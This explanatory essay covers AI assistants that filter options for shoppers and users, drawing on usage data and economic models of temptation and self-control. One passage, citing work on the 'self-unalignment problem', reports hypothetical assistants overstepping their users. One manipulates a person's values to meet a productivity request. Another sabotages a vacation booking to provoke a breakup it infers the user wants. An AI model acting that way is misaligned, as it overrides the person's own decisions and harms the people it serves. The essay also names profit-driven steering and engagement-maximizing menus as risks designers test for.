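# Option-filtering AI assistants: narrowing a person's choices before the person decides

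## What an option-filtering assistant does

An option-filtering assistant is software that searches many options for someone, removes or demotes most of them, and leaves the final choice to the person. Examples include a navigation app that offers three routes across town, a streaming service that shows a row of suggested films, and a chatbot that answers a question about running shoes with five pairs. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) calls software in this role a "curator" and describes the role as one of the most common that algorithms play in human decisions.

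Search engines and recommender systems (the software behind "you may also like") have narrowed people's choices for decades. Chatbots narrow them further. A shopper can now describe what she needs in ordinary sentences and get a handful of products, where a search page would have listed dozens. She still chooses, but she starts from the products the assistant showed her, so whoever builds the assistant has some influence over what she picks. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have each studied parts of how to use that influence well.

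### From the full set to the pick

NerdWallet, a personal-finance site, gives a sample request for shoes that would work for someone who takes a high-intensity class three times a week, has flat feet and needs extra ankle stability. The *full set* is all the options open to the person before the assistant filters them, which here means every pair the shopper could buy. The *filter* is the assistant's rule for turning the full set into a *menu*, the options left for the person to choose from. The *pick* is the person's final choice from the menu.

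The assistant makes decisions at several stages between the full set of options and the final choice. *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) describes these stages for one product. The assistant first interprets the request by asking about budget, who will use the item and which features matter, and it can also use information stored from earlier conversations. In doing so, it decides which of the shopper's words are requirements and which are wishes. If it treats "ankle stability" as a requirement, it excludes many light, low-cut shoes before anyone has looked at a price.

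Then it searches the web for prices, reviews and specifications. It can't offer a shoe it doesn't find, and some shops block it from their sites. Amazon, for example, has blocked 47 AI bots from collecting data on its site, according to PPC Land's *Rufus shows 5 products not 50*. The shopper also doesn't see most of what the search does find. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and to Google's systems in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. Through OpenAI's interface for software developers, a search returned about 37 web pages on average and the answer cited about three, though uncited pages may still have shaped the answer.

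The assistant then cuts the list. *What Makes Rufus Tick?* (Mars United Commerce, 2025) examined over 1,000 products recommended by Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and found none rated below four stars. A four-star minimum is easy to defend, but it also excludes a good shoe whose rating is pulled down by a few angry early reviews. ChatGPT's shopping tool lets shoppers do part of the filtering. *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First* (International Business Times UK) reports that at launch the tool showed shoppers 10 to 15 candidates and let them swipe each one right or left. The tool adjusted the search as they swiped.

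Last, the assistant writes up the remaining options as a buyer's guide with the top products, their differences and their trade-offs. It decides how many to list, in what order and in what words. The shopper then clicks through to a retailer and decides whether to buy a pair.

The filter is the combined effect of all these stages, with some chance involved, rather than a single fixed rule. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated each question, two ChatGPT answers had on average 18% of their products in common. The figure was 29% for Gemini, Google's chatbot, and 42% for the AI summaries in Google Search. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, but a shopper who asks the same question twice will still often get two different lists.

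### Hard and soft filters

A *hard filter* removes options so that the person can no longer choose them. A company's travel tool that blocks any fare above a limit is a hard filter for an employee who has no other way to book. A *soft filter* hides options or ranks them low but leaves them reachable. Some designs fall in between. In the experiment *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants could select only from the five books that a shopping assistant displayed, but they could ask for another five.

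Consumer shopping assistants mostly filter softly, leaving people free to look at other products, and there is now decent evidence of what people do with that freedom. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's chatbot conversations to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among shoppers who had not visited the store in the past week, visits to the product the assistant had named rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day. On days when these shoppers opened a product page at that store, they viewed a product from their own answer 44% of the time. When the researchers compared the shoppers' browsing with a similar answer given to someone else, the match rate fell to 1.5%.

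The menu strongly directs attention, but views of products that the answer had not named also rose, from 1.4 per 100 answers to between 2.6 and 3.5. Shoppers looked at two or more products in 31% of these visits, compared with 26% of their other visits. The study is observational, and its authors, who work for a company called Scrunch AI, could see visits but not purchases. A Gartner survey, reported in IT-Online's *Consumers more willing to use GenAI for gift recommendations* (2026), similarly found that people who use AI for holiday shopping ideas consult 4.48 sources on average, compared with 3.24 for people who don't.

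### What filtering is not

An assistant that names one product gives the person a recommendation they can only accept or refuse. The line between recommending and filtering can be unclear, because an assistant can list six products and still name a favorite. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a first-person preference ("my pick would be...") in 79% of the ChatGPT answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI summaries.

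Under full delegation, the person doesn't choose. Since November 2025, Amazon's Rufus has been able to buy a product by itself once the price falls to a target the customer has set, and the customer has 24 hours to cancel. The step from filtering to delegation can be very small. For example, Amazon says a parent planning a birthday party can select the suggested items one by one or ask the assistant to put them all in the cart.

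At the other end, some tools only inform. Amazon offers a year of price history on hundreds of millions of products. A price chart may well change what someone buys, but it doesn't remove any options.

### Why people want a filter, and why the last step stays with them

The most obvious reason to use an option-filtering assistant is that nobody can look through hundreds of millions of products, and few people want to look through even the small fraction that are shoes. Tracy Poulliot, an executive at Walmart, told The Business Times in *Who picked this gift?* (2026) that customers now expect AI tools "to help narrow that funnel". In the survey behind L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026), comparing options and narrowing them to a short list made up 53% of the use of AI in shopping, while final decisions made up 21%.

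A less obvious reason is that people know their own tastes only roughly. In an invented example from Song and colleagues, Alice must choose among three routes. On her own, she picks the best route 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best for it the other 10%. If her navigation app shows her only the best and the worst, she chooses correctly every time, because the route she sometimes confuses with the best is gone. The benefit depends on which route the app removes. If it had shown her only the second-best and the worst, she could not have chosen the best.

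Designers have their own reasons to leave the final choice to the person. Assistants make mistakes, and OpenAI warns that its shopping tool may get prices or availability wrong and directs people to the merchant's site to check. One assistant also serves people with very different tastes, and offering several options lets each person correct its guess. Designers can also learn what the person wanted from the choice they make.

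Most people are not ready to let an AI assistant decide for them. Accenture surveyed 4,048 US consumers in August 2026, and ConsumerAffairs reported the results in *Nearly 3 in 10 shoppers trust AI more than themselves*. 73% were open to working with an AI shopping agent, but only 22% would let it decide what to buy and 8% would let it buy on its own.

### One person, two desires

The shopper with flat feet knows roughly what she wants and has trouble finding it. Often, though, people have trouble sticking to what they decided earlier. For example, a man resolves on Sunday to eat lighter and spend less on deliveries. At nine on Wednesday evening, hungry after a long day, he opens a delivery app and asks for ideas. If the menu lists a lentil soup, a grain bowl and a double cheeseburger, he orders the cheeseburger and is annoyed with himself the next morning. If it lists only the soup and the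 bowl, he orders the soup.

Both desires are his. Sunday's reflects his *long-run ranking*, which is how he ranks the options when he decides calmly and in advance. Wednesday's reflects his *temptation ranking*, which is how strongly each option tempts him at the moment of choice. Economists have built formal models of how the two interact. An assistant that learns from his past orders will put cheeseburgers at the top because he has ordered so many, while one that follows his resolution will leave them out. Showing him every option also favors the cheeseburger, because he will see the list at nine on a Wednesday, when he is tempted. But it isn't obvious that the assistant should always follow his Sunday resolution. The resolution may have been too strict, or he may have a good reason to make an exception, such as a birthday.

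### How common these assistants are

Estimates of how many people shop with AI differ by a factor of three, probably because the surveys cover different groups and use different questions. Digiday's *How shoppers are adopting AI for product research ahead of Black Friday* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Brainlabs found 13% of shoppers in the US and UK use AI for product research, up from 6% a year earlier, and that the consultancy Bain put the share of consumers at 42%. L.E.K. Consulting arrived at about 30% of US consumers in April 2026. NerdWallet cites a study by the company Product.ai in which 43% of US online shoppers had used an assistant for product research in the past 90 days. All of these firms do business with brands or retailers, so their figures call for some caution. Pew Research Center has no such stake. Its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults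 use chatbots for any purpose, but its list of uses does not include shopping.

Amazon says that over 350 million customers worldwide have used its AI shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping. US retail sites got 91% more visits from AI tools on Cyber Monday 2026 than the year before, according to Adobe figures that CBS News reported in *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026). But Adobe counts only clicks on links, and Iannelli and Ai found that 89% of store visits after an assistant's recommendation showed no sign of its link. Most shoppers searched for the product or went to the store on their own, so link counts miss most of the assistants' effect.

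Published figures suggest that AI shopping assistants show three to eight products per request. City News Service's *In an Age of AI Shopping Assistants, Conventional Wisdom Prevails* gives a figure of four to six, which is a plausible middle, but it cites no source and no published measurement supports it. PPC Land reports that Rufus shows roughly five products where a search page showed 50, citing an April 2026 analysis by the head of Workflow Labs, who had reviewed other people's published research. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong* also described five products per answer, not long after Rufus opened to all US customers in 2024. Mars United Commerce came closest to an actual count. It collected about 1,000 products from roughly 300 prompts, which is three or four per prompt, or more if it counted repeated products once. The president of Profitero Plus, its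 partner in that work, gives a figure of eight items per search for AI agents in general, as quoted in EMARKETER's *FAQ on AI shopping assistants*.

### The designer's decisions

The designer of the delivery app's filter first has to work out whether taking the cheeseburger off the menu changes which of his desires the man acts on, or only annoys him. Then she must choose which desire the filter should serve. She also has to decide how many dishes to show, since a longer menu suits more moods but can bring the cheeseburger back. The same app serves thousands of other people, and a ranking that suits most of them may leave some worse off than they would be with no assistant. Finally, she has to order the dishes and describe them, and both can affect the choice.

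The man's orders then come back to her as data that is hard to interpret, because a month of soup may mean that he likes soup or that the app showed him little else. She can vary the menus to find out, though this will make some of his dinners worse. She also has to ask how much control he has when he taps one of three dishes, and at what point helpful narrowing becomes manipulation. She needs a way to test the filter for *steering*, which means using it to move his choice toward an end that is not his own, such as the app's profit on each order, and a way to correct the filter if she finds any.

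## How removing options changes which desire wins

Taking the cheeseburger off the menu can help the man with the delivery app in two ways. He may order a dinner he is happier with the next morning, or he may order the soup he would have ordered anyway, but without the effort of resisting the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) puts both effects into one formula, which much of the later theory of temptation extends or disputes.

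In one example, a woman decides on lunch in two steps. In the morning, when she isn't hungry, she chooses a restaurant, which determines her menu. At lunchtime, she craves a hamburger and chooses from that menu. If she picked a vegetarian restaurant, she can't order a hamburger, though she may still have to resist a dessert. An option-filtering assistant can take over the morning step by determining which options she will have when she is hungry.

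### What a menu is worth

In the model, each option has a long-run score u and a temptation score v. The value of a menu A, as the woman judges it in the morning, is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y can each be any option on the menu. The first term describes her pick. She takes the option with the highest sum u + v, which is a compromise between her two desires. The second term is the pull of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not she takes it. If she gives in and takes that option, its v cancels out and the menu is worth only the u of what she eats. If she takes something else, she loses the difference between the two temptation scores, and this difference is the cost of resisting temptation.

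Dean (2017), in *Preference for Commitment*, a set of lecture slides, scores three dishes as follows.

| Dish | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If the man with the delivery app has these scores and sees all three dishes, he picks the burger, and the menu is worth 5 − 4 = 1. If the assistant keeps only the top two dishes, what he eats depends on how it ranks them.

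| Ranking used | Menu | Pick | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | Salad, fish | Salad | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| v | Burger, fish | Burger | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| u + v | Burger, salad | Burger | 5 − 4 = 1 |

An assistant fitted to his past orders will tend toward the last ranking, because his orders follow the sum u + v. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) model recommender systems that learn from clicks in the same way. Such an assistant predicts his orders well, but he still ends up with the dinner he would have ordered from the full set. More orders won't fix this, since every order reflects the same sum. Gul and Pesendorfer instead infer u from how a person ranks single-dish menus, which amounts to asking what he would commit to in advance.

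Removing an option can also benefit a person without changing what he picks. Suppose the man is only half as easily tempted, so that fish has a v of 0.5 and the burger a v of 2. He then picks the salad from the full set, but the menu is worth 4 − 2 = 2 with the burger and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 without it. Because he orders salad in both cases, a designer who looked only at his orders would conclude that removing the burger had no effect.

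### Set Betweenness

Gul and Pesendorfer start from how a person ranks menus and show that their formula fits the rankings that meet four conditions. Three are close to standard conditions in economics: the person can rank all menus consistently, tiny changes to a menu don't make its value jump, and mixing each of two menus with the same third menu by lottery doesn't reverse their order. The fourth, *Set Betweenness*, is new. It requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B.

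For someone who feels no temptation, adding the options in a worse menu B to menu A changes nothing, because he can ignore them. Set Betweenness allows added options to make a menu worse. For a person who is tempted, salad alone is worth 4 and fish alone 2, but the two together are worth 3 because resisting the fish takes effort. The burger alone is worth 1, and adding salad leaves the value at 1 because he gives in to the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus meets all four conditions exactly when some u and v reproduce it through the formula.

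Under the formula, no menu is worth more than its best dish alone, so the ideal filter leaves only the salad and the man has nothing to choose. Any reason for a longer menu has to come from outside the model. The obvious reason is that the assistant, or the man himself, isn't sure he will want salad.

### Overwhelming temptation and Strotz

Some people choose the option with the highest v rather than compromising, and use u only to break ties. Gul and Pesendorfer call this case *overwhelming temptation*. The menu's value is then the u of the chosen option. This is the limit of their model as resisting temptation becomes impossibly hard.

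In the lunch example, the man now picks the fish from a menu of salad and fish, because the fish has a pull of 1 and the salad has a pull of 0, so the menu is worth 2. Ranking by u now gets him the salad only if nothing else is on the menu. For someone like this, a designer has to check that the best dish left on the menu is also the most tempting.

The same behavior follows from an older model that the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955. *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) describes a present self who judges menus by u and a future self who chooses from them by v. Dekel and Lipman find it implausible that a slight change in temptation can cause a sudden drop in a menu's value under this model. If fish and salad are equally tempting, the future self breaks the tie by choosing the salad, and the menu is worth 4. If the fish becomes slightly more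 tempting, the value drops to 2.

The two models differ on whether removing the burger benefits the man. In Strotz's model, the man on Sunday and the man on Wednesday are two selves with different preferences. A change counts as a clear gain only if it leaves every self better off, and removing the burger leaves Wednesday's self worse off. Taking away an option can therefore never be a clear gain in this model. Gul and Pesendorfer describe one person whose ranking of menus doesn't change. He takes his craving into account and still prefers the menu without the burger, so he is better off with the burger removed.

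No record of his orders could settle this, because both models predict the same orders. The disagreement is about whose judgment counts. The designer has to decide separately whether the long-run ranking deserves priority.

### Effort or chance

It is also hard to infer temptation from the menus people prefer, because different accounts of temptation can explain the same preferences. The man values a menu of salad and fish at 3, between the values of salad alone and fish alone. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, he would always pick the salad and lose 1 in value by resisting the fish. But he may instead expect to give in to the fish on some days and pick the salad on others. Dekel and Lipman prove that a Strotz model with random temptation can reproduce every menu value in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

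In their construction, the person picks the option with the highest total of v plus a random fraction of u, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. Salad beats fish only when the fraction is above one half, so he eats salad on half the days and fish on the other half. The average u is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, the same value as before. When the burger is on the menu, he picks it every day, so those menus are still worth 1.

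These two men would give a designer the same answers about which menus they prefer. Removing the fish would spare one of them some effort but change what the other eats on half of his days. To tell them apart, the designer also has to know what they pick when the tempting option stays on the menu.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, collected both kinds of data from 120 people in a laboratory at New York University. For a dull task, participants watched a number that changed every second and entered it when prompted. They could earn $2 for each of five correct answers. The temptation was to read a strange personal story that another participant had written at the start. Anyone who read it during the task would be paid for only four of the five prompts.

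Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Whatever they ranked first, they had at least a 50% chance of getting the free choice. Toussaert could therefore observe people facing a temptation they had asked her to remove.

The most common ranking, given by 43 people (36%), put no access first, free choice second and guaranteed access last, which fits someone who expects to resist temptation but would rather not have to. The share falls to 23% under a stricter count based on how much money or extra time people would give up to get the menu they preferred. Only 2.5% gave the ranking that fits overwhelming temptation. Nearly all of the 43 predicted that they would resist, and only one of them read the story when given the free choice, compared with over 20% of the other participants.

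These results support the explanation based on effort over the one based on chance, at least for this group. They also suggest that a filter can help people even when it doesn't change what they choose. But a stranger's story that costs at most $2 is only a mild temptation. People who resist it in a laboratory may not resist a burger when they are hungry. Participants also did worse on the task when they had the free choice, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that resisting temptation hurt their performance.

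### When the burger stays within reach

The examples so far assume a hard filter. Most consumer assistants use soft filters, which leave the burger a few taps away or for sale in another app. If the burger still tempts the man, the calculation should include it.

Anwar and colleagues model this problem. A person chooses between the system's recommendation and an outside option according to a weighted mix of u and v, and the system tries to maximize the u of whatever the person consumes. One of the three authors had experienced this problem. That author's first Netflix DVD, *Lawrence of Arabia*, went back unwatched after four months. The author finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

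In the lunch example, suppose the app shows only salad and fish, but the burger remains available elsewhere. The man orders the burger because its sum of 5 beats both dishes. A chicken sandwich with a u of 1.5 and a v of 4 would rank third by u, so the app would leave it out. But its sum is 5.5, so if the app showed it, he would choose it over the burger and get a slightly better meal. With a hard filter, showing the sandwich would do harm, because he would choose it over the salad.

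Anwar and colleagues ran a test with 1,000 simulated users. When the outside options were more tempting and less worthwhile than the system's own items, ranking items purely by how tempting they were served users better than ranking them purely by how worthwhile they were. A method that weighed both did best in every case they report. The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the test can't show how real people respond. In the same model, adding a single item can do unlimited harm if it is tempting enough to be chosen and bad enough in the long run.

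A soft filter can also fail because the person misjudges himself. In another of Dean's examples, salad has a u of 5 and a v of 0, while the burger has a u of 1 and a v of 9. The man thinks the burger's v is only 5, so he agrees to pay a $2 penalty whenever he orders it, which takes 2 off both its u and its v. He expects the penalty to make him choose the salad, but the burger still totals −1 + 7 = 6 against the salad's 5. He eats the burger and pays the penalty, which leaves him with a long-run score of −1 instead of the 1 he would have had without it. An app that adds a delay or a surcharge to tempting dishes could leave people worse off in the same way.

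### How more suggestions give impulse more chances

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" that take turns instead of compromising. If an item appeals to system 1, the user continues without thinking. System 2 decides whether to stay only when nothing appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones.

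In one model, a feed shows one item after another. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, she stays for each further item only if impulse (system 1) keeps her there, which happens with probability p. On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) items that she wants and p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. Suppose q is 0.8, an item is worth 2 while she still wants it, and she values the time each item takes at 1. If p is zero, she watches five items on average, and the visit has a net value of 5. Raising p to 0.5 increases the average to six items but lowers the net value to 4, and at 0.8 she watches nine items for a net value of 1. Once p passes about 0.83, the time she spends is worth more than what she gets from the visit, so she quits the feed altogether.

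A platform that measures only viewing time would see steady improvement until she left. Longer sessions can equally mean she likes the videos more. Her behavior within a session doesn't show which is true, but user surveys can help.

In Section 6 of their paper, Kleinberg and colleagues replace the feed with a menu of d suggestions, like the videos YouTube offers when autoplay is off. The user scans the suggestions in random order. If one triggers an impulse, she takes it at once. If none does, system 2 compares them all and takes the best one or leaves. When each suggestion triggers an impulse with probability p, independently of the others, the chance P that she picks on impulse is

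P = 1 − (1 − p)^d.

When p is 0.1, she picks on impulse 19% of the time from two suggestions, 41% from five and 65% from ten. A longer menu gives system 2 more options to choose from, but it also makes an impulsive choice more likely.

Their theorem for this setting describes how system 2 behaves and gives exact formulas for any d. System 2 takes the best suggestion if its value reaches a certain threshold and otherwise leaves. The formulas give the average number of items consumed and the value of a visit to the user. They become simple for someone who wants just one video. Suppose that each suggestion is worth either 1 or 4 with equal probability, as in one of the paper's own calculations, and that each video again costs her 1 in time. System 2 then accepts only a video worth 4. If R = 1 − 0.5^d is the chance that the menu has one, then

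videos watched = P/(1 − P) + R,

value of the visit = 2.5P + 4(1 − P)R − videos watched.

The 2.5 is the average value of a video picked on impulse. With p at 0.1, the formulas give these results.

| Suggestions | Chance of an impulsive pick | Videos watched | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.61 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.98 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 27% | 1.25 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 41% | 1.66 | 1.65 |
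| 10 | 65% | 2.87 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 69% | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

This viewer benefits most from a menu of three suggestions. A platform that ran experiments to maximize viewing would end up showing her ten, the most she will tolerate, and she would lose almost all the benefit of her visit.

Across the values of p and q that Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, the number of suggestions that is best for the user tends to be lower than the number that maximizes engagement. The reverse can also happen. In their counterexample, p is 0.01, the user wants one item, and items are worth 1.011 or 1.05. Two suggestions are best for her, while one maximizes engagement. With two, she can be choosier. She leaves when both are worth only 1.011, because staying risks getting hooked, and so she consumes less on average.

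The calculation of P, the chance of an impulsive pick, applies to a dinner menu better than the rest of the model does, because people order dinner once rather than repeatedly until the impulse passes. By this calculation, a long menu may not be a problem if each dish is unlikely to trigger an impulse. Ten suggestions that each trigger an impulse with probability 0.02 give an 18% chance of an impulsive pick, about the same as two suggestions at 0.1.

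### Where the assumptions may fail

The two models have different implications for a menu with many mildly tempting dishes. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, only the most tempting dish matters, so once the burger is gone, nine equally tempting desserts are no harder to resist than one. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, each dessert adds another chance of giving in. Both models support removing the most tempting dish, but only the second also supports shortening the list. Toussaert's experiment doesn't show which model is right, because it had only one temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation might build up as a menu grows, but they rule this out to keep their model close to the standard one. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) object that the Set Betweenness axiom excludes plausible kinds of temptation, some of which may matter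 in applications.

Adding u and v may also be the wrong way to combine them. Gul and Pesendorfer's model implies that a man who can resist the burger when the alternative is fish, and the fish when the alternative is salad, can also resist the burger when the alternative is salad, which seems too strong. Dean presents an alternative by the economists Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, in which a person has a fixed stock of willpower and can resist a temptation if its pull exceeds that of his choice by no more than that amount. With the original lunch scores and a willpower of 3, the man can turn down the burger for fish, a gap in pull of 3, but not for salad, a gap of 4. He eats the burger if the app shows only burger and salad, but the fish if the app adds it. A designer who believed this model would keep a compromise dish on the menu, even though neither u nor u + v ranks it first.

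Two fixed scores per dish may not be enough, either. In Toussaert's experiment, 41 of the 120 participants ranked the free choice above both of the other menus, which violates Set Betweenness. The natural explanation is that they didn't yet know what they would want. In Dean's example, a person choosing in spring between cocoa and lemonade for a day in October sensibly keeps both available until he knows the weather. Another eight participants ranked the free choice last, below even guaranteed access to the story. Toussaert suggests they might feel guiltier about giving in when they could have done otherwise. If so, how a person feels about a pick depends on what else was on the menu, which a fixed score for each dish can't capture.

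The most practical difficulty for the delivery app is telling a change of mind from temptation. The man who resolved on Sunday to eat lighter and ordered a burger on Wednesday may have been tempted, or he may have skipped lunch and been hungrier than he expected. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes a standard way to separate temptation from uncertainty by delaying both options equally, so that neither offers an immediate reward. The app could ask him on Wednesday evening to order for Thursday as well. If he picks the burger for Wednesday and the soup for Thursday, temptation is the likelier explanation, though he may also expect to be less hungry on Thursday. If he picks the burger for both days, the designer should doubt that he still prefers soup in the long run.

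## Deciding which of a person's desires the filter should serve

A teacher has Thursday evening free and could work, see friends or watch television. When she planned her week on Sunday, she ranked work first, friends second and television last. By Thursday evening she is tired, and television appeals to her most. She asks her assistant what to do tonight, and it can offer at most three suggestions.

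Suppose her options have the following scores, where u is her long-run ranking on Sunday and v is her temptation ranking at seven on Thursday. Options of the same kind score about the same.

| Evening | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 6 | 0 |
| Friends | 4 | 3 |
| Television | 0 | 5 |

The designer could have the assistant follow either of four policies, and each produces a different menu.

| Policy | Menu |
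|---|---|
| Follow the long-run ranking | Grading essays, planning lessons, an online course |
| Follow what she wants now | Three television series |
| Combine the desires by a fixed rule (here, equal weights) | Dinner with old colleagues, a quiz night, a walk with a neighbor |
| Offer the best option for each desire | Grading essays, dinner with old colleagues, one series |

Three of the menus contain only one kind of evening, because an assistant that sorts by a single score fills every place with the highest-scoring kind. All four are soft filters, since the teacher can turn on the television no matter what the assistant suggests.

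### Follow the long-run ranking

In *Brave New World?* (2024), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and co-author of *Nudge*, argues in detail for helping people act on their long-term interests. He proposes AI "choice engines", which ask people about their situation and preferences and then recommend one or more options.

The argument begins with present bias, the tendency to give future costs and benefits too little weight. In one study that Sunstein cites, car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs the same weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Governments can respond with labels, taxes or bans, but these treat everyone alike and may affect the wrong people. Calorie labels, for example, seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. A choice engine could adapt its advice to each person. It also needn't share the person's present bias, although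 Sunstein warns that language models show some human biases.

Choice engines can put more or less pressure on people. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks, while a highly paternalistic one might forbid some options. Sunstein generally favors leaving people free to choose, because their tastes differ. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that personalized choice engines can respect that freedom while helping people avoid harm to their future selves.

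Sunstein assumes that the teacher is the same person on Sunday, on Thursday and next year, and that a rational person cares about her well-being at all of these times. Someone who sees a life as a series of separate selves could reject this. Even if Sunstein is right, Sunday's ranking may be wrong. Thursday evening is part of her life too, and on Sunday she was rested and may have underestimated how tired she would be by then. Sunstein acknowledges that people can miss good things by being too patient.

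A deeper objection is that a person may have no single "true" ranking for the assistant to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who try to recover true preferences by removing the effects of psychological errors from people's choices, because this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Thoma (2020), reviewing a book in which Sugden develops the criticism, notes that people's choices often change with context, even when the context seems irrelevant to the choice. Such choices don't fit any one consistent ranking.

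*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification, arguing that it doesn't require an inner rational agent if "rational" refers to how a person's attitudes fit together rather than how well she reasons. A designer who accepted this would look for the ranking that best fits everything else the teacher values. But putting work first might fit those values as well as putting friends first.

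Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay criticizing Sunstein's proposal, raises the more practical problem of who decides whether watching television on a Thursday when she is tired is a failure of self-control or a sensible way to rest. If the assistant decides, it sets the standard by which it corrects her. After a year of choosing from its menus, she may have come to share its view, so her agreement would be weak evidence that the view was right.

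The essay also argues that people lose their judgment if they don't use it. It cites a study in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it. The study measured how well students learned schoolwork, so it is only indirect evidence about people's ability to decide what they want. The problem of who defines a bias doesn't depend on this study.

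The case for following a person's long-run ranking is therefore strongest when she set it herself, with this kind of decision in mind, and still agrees with it afterward. A designer who infers from a teacher's job that she should be grading essays has much less evidence of what the teacher wants.

### Follow what the person wants now

At seven on Thursday, the teacher knows things she didn't know on Sunday. She may have had a bad day, or an old friend may have texted that he is in town. An assistant that follows her current wishes can benefit from this knowledge without learning all the details. The Cosmos Institute essay quotes John Stuart Mill making a similar argument for liberty, that people know far more about their own circumstances than outsiders do. Following her current wishes also means the designer doesn't have to judge whether wanting to watch television is a weakness.

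The obvious objection is present bias. If the teacher is tired every Thursday, the filter will keep suggesting television, even if she regrets watching it every Friday.

What she wants at seven may also depend on what the assistant shows her. If people's choices change with irrelevant features of the context, as Thoma notes, putting a series at the top of the list might make her want to watch it. The assistant would then be serving a desire it had helped create.

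The assistant has less to guess when a person makes an explicit request. If a teacher asks for something to watch, she has already decided between relaxing and grading, and a list of grading tasks would irritate her. If she only asks what to do tonight, the assistant has to guess, and her choices on past Thursdays, when she was tired, don't establish what she wants this time.

### Combine the desires by a fixed rule

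A compromise gives some weight to both Sunday's ranking and Thursday's desire. If w is the weight on the long-run ranking, the assistant can score each evening as

score = w × u + (1 − w) × v.

Work then scores 6w, friends 3 + w, and television 5 − 5w. Television scores highest if w is below one third, friends if w is between one third and 0.6, and work if w is above 0.6. The teacher can inspect the rule and change the weight, and the designer can test the rule before anyone uses it.

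But the designer can't work out from the scores what w should be. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.65 turns every evening with friends into an evening of work. The rule also gives the same answer whenever the scores are the same, so a desire that narrowly loses on one evening will lose on every similar evening. A weekly quota, such as two evenings for work, two for friends and one for television, would fix this, but someone would still have to set it.

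A more basic difficulty is that people are often in conflict with themselves. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and a co-author, 2023) discusses this difficulty for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. In its simple model, a person consists of several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure that turns the parts' wishes into actions. "What the person wants" could mean the result of that procedure or what the individual parts want.

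An assistant that serves only the result can neglect some of the parts. In one of their examples, a person asks for help to be more productive at work, and the assistant could succeed by making her care less about friends, family, sports and art. A capable system might infer that she doesn't "really" want this and do it anyway, because it fits her request. The teacher's assistant could have a similar effect by leaving out invitations. If she spent enough evenings working, her friends might stop inviting her. She would then feel less conflict because one of her desires had faded, and she might rate the assistant more highly.

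Serving the parts directly can go wrong too. In the essay's other example, someone asks for help choosing a vacation to take with their partner. The assistant concludes that, after years of reflection, the person would want to break up, so it books a horrible place in order to provoke a fight. The assistant has replaced the person's way of reaching decisions with its own.

A better bargaining procedure between the parts might still favor some of them unfairly. Kulveit and his co-author worry that parts whose values are easy to calculate would have an advantage. An assistant can easily count the teacher's graded essays and minutes of television, but it can't easily measure what a friendship is worth to her. They also discuss a theorem by the researcher Andrew Critch that an efficient compromise between parties with different beliefs must increasingly favor whoever predicts events best. An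 important desire could therefore lose influence because it came with a poor forecast.

Asking the teacher how she wants to settle such conflicts helps less than it seems, because she may be conflicted about that too. She might want a weight of 0.8 on Sunday and 0.3 on Thursday. These thought experiments show that a rising satisfaction score can't rule out such harm, because the assistant may have changed the person who gives the score. They don't show how often real assistants cause it.

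### Offer the best option for each desire

The last policy avoids choosing a weight. The assistant finds the most useful piece of work, the best evening with friends and the best series, and the teacher chooses among them. An argument in Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) supports this approach, although the paper doesn't discuss menus.

A choice is hard, in Wang's sense, when neither option is better and the two aren't equally good either. Wang's everyday example is choosing between a vacation in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. The traveler can test whether the options are equal by imagining a slight improvement to one, such as a few euros off the price of Lisbon. If they had been equal, the discount would make Lisbon the better choice. If the traveler is still torn, the options are *incommensurable*.

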